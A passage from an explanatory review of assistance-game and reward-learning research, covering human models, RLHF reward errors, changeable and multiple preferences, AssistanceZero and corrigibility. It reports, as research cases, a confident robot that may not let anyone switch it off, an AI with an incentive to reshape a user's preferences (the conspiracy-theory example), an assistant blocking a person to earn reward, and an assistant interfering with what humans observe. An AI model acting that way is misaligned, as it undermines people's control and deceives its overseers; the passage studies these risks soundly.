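Hong and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated biases and with recordings of ten people trying to land a spacecraft in a game. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed. The estimate of the reward improved steadily as the assumed model moved from a near-optimal pilot towards the players' actual behaviour. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward in the game was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The bound also covers only the error in θ, and the researchers point out that a small error in θ can cause a large loss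 in some environments.

Knowing what kind of mistakes people make seems to matter more than knowing how many they make. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming a human is Boltzmann-rational impaired inference far more than differences between types of irrationality did. One of its simulated humans looks only a few steps ahead, so they go to a nearby reward and miss a larger one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

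Recent work on language models has found related problems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that scores each answer. The usual model assumes that answers with higher scores win more often, according to a logistic formula. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a counterexample with four answers, a, b, c and d, in which people prefer b to d 98 per cent of the time, d to c 94 per cent and c to b 64 per cent. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. The average log-odds favour a and b over c and d, but the best-fitting scores give a and b the lower average.

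A powerful optimiser makes errors in a learned reward worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a learned reward into a part that tracks what people find acceptable and a spurious part that was only correlated with it in the training data. Optimising the sum can push a system towards outputs that score highly on the spurious part, and the paper gives an example in which this lowers the rate at which people actually accept the outputs.

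There is also a reassuring bound. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), the loss from optimising a learned reward r̂ instead of the true reward r is at most

$$\max_{y,y'}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))-(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))\big],$$

where y and y′ are any two possible outputs. If the learned reward is within δ of the true one everywhere, the loss can't exceed 2δ. Russell's hope that a slightly wrong target would cause only a slight loss is correct in that case. The difficulty is the word "everywhere". People can give evidence about the outputs they have seen, but an optimiser may choose one that nobody has ever seen, and there the error might be much larger than δ.

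Some researchers try to reduce the mismatch between the model and the person. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the assumed level of rationality from one comparison to another, so that comparisons distorted by bias count for less. This wouldn't be enough for the robot at the desk. If every round counted half as much, the odds after ten rounds would be 81 to 1 instead of 6,561 to 1, but they would still favour "approves" and keep growing. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changes the person instead. Teaching people a particular model of preference moved their stated preferences towards it. That makes the data easier to interpret, but the answers may no longer describe what these people originally wanted.

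### How wide is the safety margin?

The obvious remedy is to widen Θ. Suppose the desk-clearing robot's Θ also includes the hypothesis that the owner objects to 90 per cent of handwritten batches and 10 per cent of the others, with a prior probability 500 times lower than that of "approves". Each objection to a handwritten batch multiplies the odds in favour of the new hypothesis by 9, and a round with no handwriting and no objection doesn't change them. After three objections to handwritten batches, the odds have grown by a factor of 729, so the new hypothesis is more likely than "approves".

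The designers still have to think of handwriting. They could add a thousand candidate features and hope the right one is among them. If each feature turns up at random in half of all rounds, a given wrong feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the owner's objections over ten rounds, so about one will match by accident. With a million candidates, the robot needs about twenty rounds to narrow them down as far. The number of rounds therefore grows slowly as candidates are added, but the computation grows much faster, especially if the owner may care about combinations of features. Work on assistance games still tends to take the set of possible goals as given. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, starts from a fixed Θ and a prior that both players know.

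Richer evidence could also help. The owner might say, "Please keep anything handwritten," which is much more informative than an unexplained objection. But the robot would need a model of how people speak, since they are often vague and don't always mean what they say. It also wouldn't learn much from the request if it had no concept of handwriting.

Some defenders of assistance games doubt that small errors in the human model would lead to catastrophe. There is abundant evidence that people don't want to be killed, so a robot's model would have to be very wrong for the robot to conclude that killing them was fine. These defenders admit that the margin for error might still be narrow, particularly because a confident robot may not let anyone switch it off.

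Critics reply that the margin depends on where the evidence comes from. Everyday behaviour may show clearly that people want to stay alive, but it gives little evidence about which of several very strange futures they would prefer. Hardly anyone will spend today writing a program that brings about a utopia, and a robot that models people as Boltzmann-rational could infer that nobody wants one. Small changes to the model might then completely change the robot's ranking of those futures. Defenders answer that people can also describe the futures they would hate, and that the results might be acceptable with enough work on how to interpret such statements.

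This disagreement is hard to settle with existing results. The bound for learned rewards applies only if the error is small for every option, and the experiments with real people involve tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft. For AI systems to help people build a better model of human behaviour, the off switch has to be reliable while the model is still wrong. Carey therefore wanted the switch to depend on as little of the model as possible.

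## Can the framework handle humans who are uncertain, fallible, changing or many?

The human in the 2016 game knows θ exactly, plays optimally, never changes their mind and is the robot's only principal. To model people more realistically, later assistance games dropped these assumptions one at a time, but each game needed a new assumption to replace the one it dropped.

### A human who makes mistakes

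In the 2016 solution, the coordinator gives the human a rule to follow, so the robot knows what each action means. This doesn't work if the human makes mistakes. The robot then has to estimate how likely each kind of person is to take each action. This estimate is circular because a person's choice depends on what the robot will conclude from it, and the robot's conclusion depends on how it expects people to choose.

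Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, dealt with this by borrowing a model of teaching from cognitive science. Their human is Boltzmann-rational and sees the robot's move a^R before choosing, and the robot updates its belief b accordingly:

$$\pi_H(a^H\mid s,b,a^R;\theta)\propto e^{\lambda Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)},\qquad b'(\theta)\propto \pi_H(a^H\mid s,b,a^R;\theta)\,b(\theta).$$

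Q is the reward the human and robot can expect to earn from then on, so it depends on the robot's new belief b′, which depends on the human's policy. A solution is a *fixed point*, where the human's way of choosing actions and the robot's way of interpreting them are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues find one for the last step of the game and work backwards.

They tested the method in a simulated kitchen with four recipes. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal at different values of λ.

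| Human's reliability | Human ignores the robot, robot uses standard IRL | Human teaches, robot expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| λ = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| λ = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

A fairly reliable teacher therefore does better than a perfect cook who ignores the robot. But the two columns differ in both the human and the robot, so they don't show which difference explains the better result. In the kitchen simulations by Malik and colleagues, it was mostly the human's behaviour. A noisy teacher succeeded 96.9 per cent of the time with a robot that expected noisy teaching, and 97.2 per cent with one that expected a perfect expert who wasn't teaching.

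How the robot interprets the human's actions can still affect the outcome. In one example from Fisac and colleagues, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes they want salad. The human waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects the human to teach it infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it makes soup. A robot running standard IRL fails after seeing the same actions.

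Malik and colleagues made this kind of solution much cheaper to compute. Instead of searching through every rule that the human might follow, their method starts from a plan σ for the robot, which specifies an action a^R now and a follow-up plan v(a^H) for each thing the human might do. In the kitchen, one such plan is to prepare bread, then finish the soup if the human prepares tomatoes and the sandwich if they prepare bread. Someone who knows θ and this plan can simply pick the action that leads to the best result. The value of the plan in state s, which here includes θ, is therefore

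$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_{a^H}\sum_{s'}T(s,a^H,a^R,s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

This modifies the *Bellman update*, the standard step for computing values backwards from the end of a problem. The change cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|. In the kitchen with two recipes, the solver considers 4 actions instead of 64, and the solution is still optimal.

With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. With a third ingredient, the new method took five seconds, and the standard one had not finished after two hours.

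To allow for mistakes, Malik and colleagues replace the maximum over human actions with an average, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. The human can be Boltzmann-rational or follow any other pattern of mistakes, as long as the robot knows the pattern and it depends only on the values of the actions. This second condition is stronger than it looks, because those values must already account for how the robot will respond, even if the human then chooses badly. The model therefore excludes someone who cooks carefully but has no idea what the robot believes.

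Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They told the participants which robot expected to be taught and which would just observe. The robot that expected teaching did only marginally better over all the tasks (p = 0.08), but clearly better on the hardest one, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, which suggests that they taught even the one that wasn't expecting it. The tasks lasted only two steps and ten of the participants had a technical background, so this is weak evidence, but it points the other way from the experiment with coloured tiles, in which the literal robot had a slight lead.

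*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* adds an argument for expecting teaching. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and two blocks already stand one on top of the other. To build shape A, the next block must go at the side. To build shape B, it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot expects an expert who ignores it, and gives shape A a probability of b. If the person puts a block at the side, that probability rises to at most

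$$\frac{2b}{1+b},$$

however rational the robot takes the person to be. If b is 1/4, the result is 0.4, so the robot goes on to build B. Placing a block on top would only make it certain of B. Someone who wants A therefore has no way to stop the robot from building B.

A robot that expects to be taught can resolve the ambiguity by reasoning that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, where the meaning is clear, so a block at the side must mean A. The paper proves that in a special class of games, one round of such reasoning is enough to reach an optimal pair of policies. It also suggests that a robot that expects teaching gives people more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate.

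This control comes with lower accuracy when people aren't trying to teach. Suppose a quarter of people want A and the rest want B, and that people who want B and ignore the robot choose between their two good moves at random. The robot that expects an expert always builds B and is right 75 per cent of the time. The robot that expects teaching is always right with teachers, but only 62.5 per cent of the time with people who ignore it, because it mistakes half of the moves by people who want B for requests for A.

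### A human who is still finding out what they like

A person can also choose the wrong thing because they don't yet know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown.

In this version, the human asks for an arm, and the robot decides which arm to pull. The human then sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward, while the robot sees only the requests. Neither player knows θ at the start, and the human learns about it from experience. The measure of success is regret, meaning the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm.

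Suppose someone new to hot drinks would enjoy 80 per cent of cups of tea and 60 per cent of cups of coffee. They try each once, and from then on they ask for whichever has the better record. There is a 12 per cent chance that the first coffee is good and the first tea is bad. In that case they will never ask for tea again, because tea's average stays at zero, while coffee's can fall but never reaches zero.

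A robot that assumes this person knows their own taste will take each order as more evidence for coffee. If it always serves the drink they have requested most, they will miss out on one good cup in five indefinitely. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot can get stuck like this with a learner who always picks what has seemed best so far. The same robot does very well with someone who knows their taste and only slips occasionally, because its total expected regret stays finite however long they play.

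The robot can solve this by occasionally serving each drink regardless of what the person asks for, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise serving the drink they have requested most. Their record of enjoying tea will approach 80 per cent, and they will start to ask for it. Chan and colleagues show that this works for anyone who requests the drink with the best record more often than any other, with the share of wrong choices falling towards zero. The robot can thus help someone learn their own preferences without seeing whether they enjoyed any of the drinks.

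A better learner isn't always easier to help. Suppose the person follows *win-stay-lose-shift*, asking for the same drink again if they liked the last one and switching if they didn't. On their own, they would drink tea only two-thirds of the time in the long run and enjoy about 73 per cent of their cups. But the robot can tell from each request whether they liked the last cup. By keeping count, it can do as well as the best possible learner who experiences the rewards directly.

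Chan and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four arms and 50 rounds. With help, win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help. To pick the best of N arms with an error rate of at most f, the robot needs requests that carry at least

$$(1-f)\log_2 N-1$$

bits of information about which arm is best. With 16 arms and an error rate of 5 per cent, that is 2.8 bits. Across the strategies they tested, the more information the requests carried, the lower the regret with help (r = −0.82).

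The robot no longer has to assume that people know what they want, but it needs the right model of how they learn. One simulated learner asked for the arm with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise picked at random. A robot with the right model of this learner raised the learner's total reward by 2.13. A robot that assumed the learner already knew the best arm lowered it by 3.95, and four robots with the wrong model of learning also lowered it. A wrong model didn't always do harm, though, because the robot trained for this learner also improved the results of all three other imperfect learners. Chan and colleagues used only simulated learners and didn't test whether real people learn in any of these ways.

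*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to people who avoid risk, but makes the robot's task easier by letting it directly observe how much each arm's reward varies.

In all of these bandits, the person's taste is fixed and the robot only helps to uncover it, but real tastes may change. If someone comes to like tea because a robot keeps serving it, it is hard to tell whether the robot discovered a preference or created one.

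### Preferences that the machine can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, modelled the second possibility. Their *dynamic reward MDP* is an ordinary MDP in which θ can change, with a transition function

$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

Here θ stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects how they judge events, including their beliefs and emotions. The AI is the only decision-maker in the model, and its action a_t affects the next θ as well as the next state of the world. The main difficulty is deciding which θ the AI should serve, which would be unclear even if the AI knew θ at every moment. In CIRL, by contrast, a robot that learned θ would know what to maximise.

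One of their examples is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. "Maximise Alice's reward" could mean honouring either request. The problem gets worse if the assistant can influence her. Soothing her worries about her health may satisfy her more than nagging her to eat well, and she may end up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

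Another example has numbers. At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but once he has seen them he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates them at +100. If the AI counts each step as Bob rates it at the time, showing them for H steps is worth

$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2).$$

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the AI should convert Bob if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic worlds in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than the AI could achieve without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change.

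Making the AI shortsighted removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, because it counts the immediate clicks but not the later loss of trust in its recommendations, which a system that plans further ahead would take into account.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have when preferences change. The table also uses their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one.

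| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob, because he will enjoy the theories later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step, since the earlier Bob has no say |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one; it also pushes Derek into a life he hates |
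| Natural shifts | That of the person they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that person, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | There may be little or nothing that the AI is allowed to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's for the next step only | The AI recommends clickbait, and is less capable in general |
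| Privileged reward | That of one reward function chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | That of every reward function the person could come to have | For Bob, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

Under the last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, the AI should choose a Pareto-efficient policy from those that are *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that they score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function in Θ. This allows the AI to influence a person in ways that every version of the person they might become would welcome. But it also lets any possible version, however strange, veto a policy.

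These objectives replace the fixed θ with a judgement about which version of a person has authority, and that judgement can't be derived from the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers for Bob could describe a case where the influence seems desirable. Several of the objectives also need a baseline, a prediction of how the person would have changed if the AI had done nothing. That prediction may be very hard to make for a system that someone uses every day.

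The problem also affects Hadfield-Menell's earlier defence of deference, which suggested that drifting preferences would give a robot a lasting reason to check with people. A robot that maximises real-time reward and can influence how preferences drift may do better by making people easier to please before it checks. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ change in every round but avoids this problem by fixing the whole sequence before play begins.

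Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive notion of optimal behaviour when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. This hope seems reasonable, but "acceptable" is much vaguer than "optimal", and a precise target was one of CIRL's main attractions.

### Several humans who want different things

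With several people, the question of whose preferences count arises even if nobody changes their mind. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot N human principals, each with a private reward function. The robot tries to maximise a combination of these functions, such as their sum, but each person tries to maximise only their own. A coordinator therefore can't rely on people to follow its instructions.

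Learning from several people is harder than learning from one, even when they are all honest. Suppose three people each have one unit of value to divide between options A and B. Two of them give A 0.51 and B 0.49, and the third gives everything to B. If each person demonstrates their favourite, A wins by two to one, even though its total value is only 1.02 and B's is 1.98. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot that watches people choose perfectly for a while and then commits to an option can have regret that grows in proportion to time. With one human, the same approach leads to no regret.

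They also describe a method that learns more than people's favourite options. If the person in control picks something they have picked before, the robot doesn't carry it out, so people have a reason to work down their list. With M options, the best possible total value is then at most √(M log M) times what the robot achieves, up to a constant factor. The method assumes that everyone's values add up to the same amount, which is one way of giving people equal weight. That may be a fair choice, but the designers have to make it, because the robot can't learn from behaviour how to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

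People who want different things also have a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose a manager and an accountant each demonstrate a mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot makes a large batch with the average mix. The manager wants 20 per cent paperclips and the accountant wants 60. If both are honest, the batch will have 40 per cent. But if the accountant makes only paperclips, the average rises to the 60 per cent the accountant wants. The manager can respond by making only staples, which brings it down to 50. Neither can now get a better result by changing only their own demonstration, and the robot has learned only that one of them wants more paperclips than the other.

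In a second paper that year, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that this kind of exaggeration is easy to compute. If the robot averages everyone's feature counts, person i should aim for

$$\phi(\tau_i)\approx N\phi_i^*-\sum_{j\ne i}\phi(\tau_j),$$

where φᵢ* is the feature counts that person i would like the robot to produce. With two people, an ideal of 60 and an honest manager at 20, this gives 2 × 60 − 20 = 100. An algorithm can find the best demonstration in polynomial time. The calculation is closely related to the one that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used to find instructive demonstrations. With one human, shaping what the robot infers makes someone a good teacher, but with several it lets them get their way at other people's expense.

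When a robot learns from several people, making it cleverer can't in general remove their incentive to tailor their demonstrations to what they expect the others to do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that any collective decision procedure that gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do is unacceptable in some other way. It must restrict the outcome to two options, let one person choose, or pick at random between procedures of these kinds. Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem by treating each demonstration as a vote. They compare the problem with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from the people who talked to it. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by feeding it extreme examples.

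Their way around the theorem is to make the demonstrations matter to the people who give them. Each person then maximises

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i)+E[R_i(\text{robot's behaviour})],$$

where β measures how much the demonstration itself matters compared with what the robot does afterwards. Suppose rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, and each person makes one choice before the robot makes one. A person who demonstrates anything but their favourite loses at least β and can gain at most M. If β is greater than M, honesty is therefore always best. Fickinger and colleagues call such an arrangement *collegial*.

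Smaller values of β also reduce the incentive to misreport. Suppose someone values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and two other people have voted for the second and the third. An honest vote leads to a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while voting for the second option secures 0.4. If votes have no other consequences, they should vote for the second option. If they also have to live with the option they vote for, with β = 1, switching to the second option loses them 0.1 on that option and gains them only 0.067 from the result of the vote. For three voters and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a third of all possible sets of values give someone a reason to misreport when β is 0, but only a ninth when β is 1.

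The new assumption is therefore that people have enough at stake in their own demonstrations. This may be true of people who work alongside a robot and do much of the job themselves. But people can gain more by misleading a machine when it can do more with what it learns from them. In the paperclip workshop, the robot makes far more than the human, so β would be tiny.

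## Can assistance games be solved at scale, or when the players see only part of the world?

Most of the games studied so far have been tiny. Malik and colleagues' solver handled six recipes, and many of the examples have two possible goals and end after two steps. Everything except θ was also visible to both players. Recent papers have studied larger games and games where the players see less, but not yet both at once.

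### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets an assistance game in a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft. A person sees the blueprint of a house and starts building it. The assistant sees the blocks and the person's actions, but not the blueprint. Both players earn 1 whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 for each mistake. The blueprint is the reward parameter θ, and it has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The building site is a grid of 1,100 cells, and each player has over 20,000 possible actions, although few are available at any moment.

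Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human and search for the assistant's best response to it, rather than for an optimal pair of policies. This turns the game into a POMDP with one decision-maker and removes the coordinator's need to choose from an enormous set of rules for the human. For simplicity, they also assume that the human's policy depends only on the state and θ, and they cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. This looks like a misreading, because the human's policy in that paper's Corollary 1 also depends on the robot's belief, and a good teacher often needs to know what the learner already thinks.

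The POMDP is still very hard. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of p to the blueprint having a brick in some empty cell. Placing a brick there is worth

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

on average, so guessing pays only if p is above one half. An untrained assistant is right much less often than that, and the clearest lesson in its early rewards is to leave the blocks alone. This is more or less what happened with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. The shared reward made things worse, since the assistant's score also went up and down with the human's actions.

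Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. A search of this kind needs to know what will happen after each move and how good it will be. In an assistance game, the first depends on what the human does next and the second depends on θ, so the network learns to predict both. To choose an action, the assistant

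1. reads the history of the game and predicts, for every cell, how likely each type of block is in the finished house, along with what the person will probably do next;
2. tries out an action of its own in simulation, draws a human action from its predictions, and scores the two with the average reward under the predicted blueprint;
3. continues from the simulated state with new predictions that take the simulated human action into account; and
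4. after many such simulations, favours the action that the search has tried most often.

Training adjusts the network so that its predictions better match the real blueprint and the human's real actions, and so that it chooses the actions the search favours.

A full belief over Θ would need a probability for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints. The network instead outputs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers. These probabilities leave out connections between cells, such as a wall being either all brick or all wood. But the reward is a sum over cells, so the probabilities for individual cells are enough to calculate the average reward of the next action. The network also makes new predictions after every step.

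The first test used a simulated human who imitates real players, and houses that the assistant had not seen in training.

| | Share of house completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With the best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The results were the same when the researchers turned off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. A version without memory was no help, which fits the theory, because an assistant that forgets the history can't form a proper belief about θ.

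### Which human should the assistant train with?

The quality of an assistant's best response depends on the accuracy of its model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models with the recordings. Two of the models learned to build houses by maximising reward, one of them in a way that approximates the Boltzmann-rational human. Both predicted people's actions badly and built too fast, finishing nearly the whole house in ten minutes, while people finished 80 per cent. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions much better, but small errors accumulated and they completed only about 40 per cent of the house in the same time.

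The best compromise was to let an imitation model propose actions and a search choose among them. This simulated human completed 75 per cent in ten minutes and still predicted people's actions well. When the researchers tested each assistant with all eight human models, the assistants trained with reward-maximising models did worst. Boltzmann-rational models are convenient in proofs but seem to be poor partners for training assistants.

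They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained roughly the way companies train chatbots in the first stages. This second assistant first learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, then learned to imitate an experienced human helper (supervised fine-tuning). When the combined model played the human, this assistant reduced the number of human actions from 245 to 241, and AssistanceZero reduced it to 179.

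Sixteen people also built houses in the real game. After a practice round, each built the same house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1, and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would break other wrong ones itself.

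This is good evidence that a large Θ doesn't make an assistance game intractable. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are a better way to train assistants in general. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of human help to imitate, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their method with full RLHF, because people find it hard to judge a single step left or up. The participants also had the blueprint in front of them, so they knew their goal exactly and it was certain to be in Θ. The study therefore tests whether an assistant can search a huge set of goals, but not what happens when the set leaves out the right one.

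### Learning with a guarantee

AssistanceZero has no proven guarantee of finding a good policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a much simpler game, which a person and an assistant play for T rounds. In each round, the person sees the current θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and replies, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Only what the players have learned carries over to the next round. The assistant sees the reward, a source of information that the robot's policy in the 2016 game doesn't use.

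They measure success by *assistance regret*:

$$R_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}).$$

The first sum is the total reward of the best fixed policy pair, chosen with advance knowledge of every θ. The second is the total reward the players received. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the players' average reward per round eventually reaches at least α times that of the best pair. The paper's algorithms achieve this with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

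To see where 63 per cent comes from, suppose a person has two buttons and a robot can cook three dishes. The person is in one of six equally likely moods. Dish A suits moods 1 to 3, dish B suits moods 4 to 6, and dish C suits moods 2 to 5. The best plan assigns one button to A and the other to B, which satisfies the person in every mood. A planner who assigns the buttons one at a time would start with C, because it suits the most moods. Adding either A or B then covers only one more mood, for a total of five out of six.

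The more moods the existing buttons cover, the less a new one adds. Problems with these diminishing returns are called *submodular*, and choosing greedily like this always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that every game of their type has this structure, even when the human's action affects the reward directly. This is useful because a game with just five actions per player and ten possible values of θ has 5¹⁵ policy pairs, or about 30 billion. Their method is more elaborate than the greedy rule, but it uses the same diminishing returns and runs in polynomial time.

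No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless RP = NP. Choosing dishes for the buttons is a version of the *maximum coverage* problem, in which you pick k sets to cover as many items as possible. In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some k sets cover everything from cases where no k sets cover noticeably more than 63 per cent. Players with a better guarantee could distinguish them, because they would have a fair chance of finding a pair that earned clearly more than 63 per cent if full coverage was possible, and no such pair would exist otherwise. Fast randomised algorithms could then solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. That is what RP = NP means, and hardly any computer scientist believes it. This is a worst-case result, so many games may be much easier.

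### What the guarantee asks of the person

The players have to coordinate their policies as well as compute them. In the paper's solution, the person looks at all past values of θ, works out which policy pair a central planner would now choose, and plays the human half. The planner is designed to change its choice rarely, because the assistant has to learn again after each change. The assistant has the simpler task of keeping a separate record, for each human action, of which replies have brought the most reward, and adapting when the results change.

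Apart from logarithmic factors, regret then grows in proportion to T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round falls as T^(−1/4). Cutting that shortfall to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. In a second version, regret grows as T^(1/2), the best possible rate, and the same reduction takes only 100 times as many rounds. But the players must agree before the game on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, so that the person can announce each change. As with the typed reward function, the game includes no account of where the code comes from.

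The guarantee depends on both players following their algorithms, but real people don't recalculate an optimal joint plan after every round. For example, a person might have ten buttons and ten equally common moods, each of which calls for a different dish, but press the same button every time. The assistant can learn the best response to that habit, but it will satisfy the person only one time in ten, whereas the best pair of strategies would satisfy them every time.

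The game also leaves out tasks that take more than one step, where the Minecraft assistant was most useful. And although θ can change from round to round, nobody's actions can influence it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this restriction matters. If there are three possible preferences, the person has two signals, and an adversary picks each new preference after studying how the pair have played, the adversary can keep their success rate at one half or lower. The best fixed pair of strategies would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. This is a worst case, since a person's tastes don't normally change in order to make their assistant fail.

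### Games that one human action can solve

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* instead identifies games in which a single human action can resolve the robot's uncertainty. In its block-building example, shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot again starts with a probability of 1/4 for A, so it would always build B if it expected an expert.

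The solution takes four steps of reasoning. Start with a human who ignores the robot. Then imagine a literal robot that expects such a human, and usually but not always chooses the reply it thinks best. Next, work out what a person should do with that literal robot. Finally, build a robot that expects people to behave in this last way. If each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1, and the literal robot is Boltzmann-rational with a parameter of 1, the person can expect these totals:

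| | Place a block at the side | Place a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Person wants A | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Person wants B | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants A should therefore start at the side, and someone who wants B should start on top. A robot that has followed this reasoning can tell from the first block which shape to build. The reasoning depends on the literal robot's occasional mistakes, because if that robot always chose the reply it thought best, a person who wanted A would get a total of 0 from either move and have no reason to prefer one.

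The method solves the whole game exactly if two conditions hold. The sets of best teaching actions for different goals must not overlap, and using those actions must earn as much reward as the team would get if the robot knew θ from the start. The paper calls such games *action-separable*. Once the values for a fully informed team are known, checking the conditions and finding the solution takes time proportional to |Θ| · |A^H| · |A^R|.

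These conditions exclude many of the games that make CIRL interesting. Every goal needs its own action, so Θ can't have more members than the human has actions. The Minecraft game breaks this limit, with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals and about 20,000 actions, and so does the paperclip workshop, with infinitely many values of θ and three possible demonstrations. Some people in the workshop also have to give up reward to teach the robot, which nobody needs to do in an action-separable game.

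The word "corrigible" in the title also has a narrower meaning than it did for Soares and colleagues. Here it means that the person can steer the robot to any goal in Θ, however unlikely the robot thought that goal was. The robot that always builds B is incorrigible in this sense. This property is useful, but the game has no off switch, and a person who wants a third shape outside Θ has no action that would tell the robot so.

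The result also holds only in the limit of a perfectly rational person. If the robot expects a Boltzmann-rational person with λ = 3, a block at the side raises its belief in A from 0.25 to about 0.67, so it builds A. With λ = 1, the belief reaches only about 0.40, so the robot builds B.

### An assistant that hides things

Both players in these games see the same world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives each player their own observations. This makes the game a general Dec-POMDP, so the simplification in Theorem 1 no longer applies. The assistant can now also affect what the human sees.

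An action *interferes* with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if you could produce the second from the first without knowing the state of the world, for example by deleting part of the first signal.

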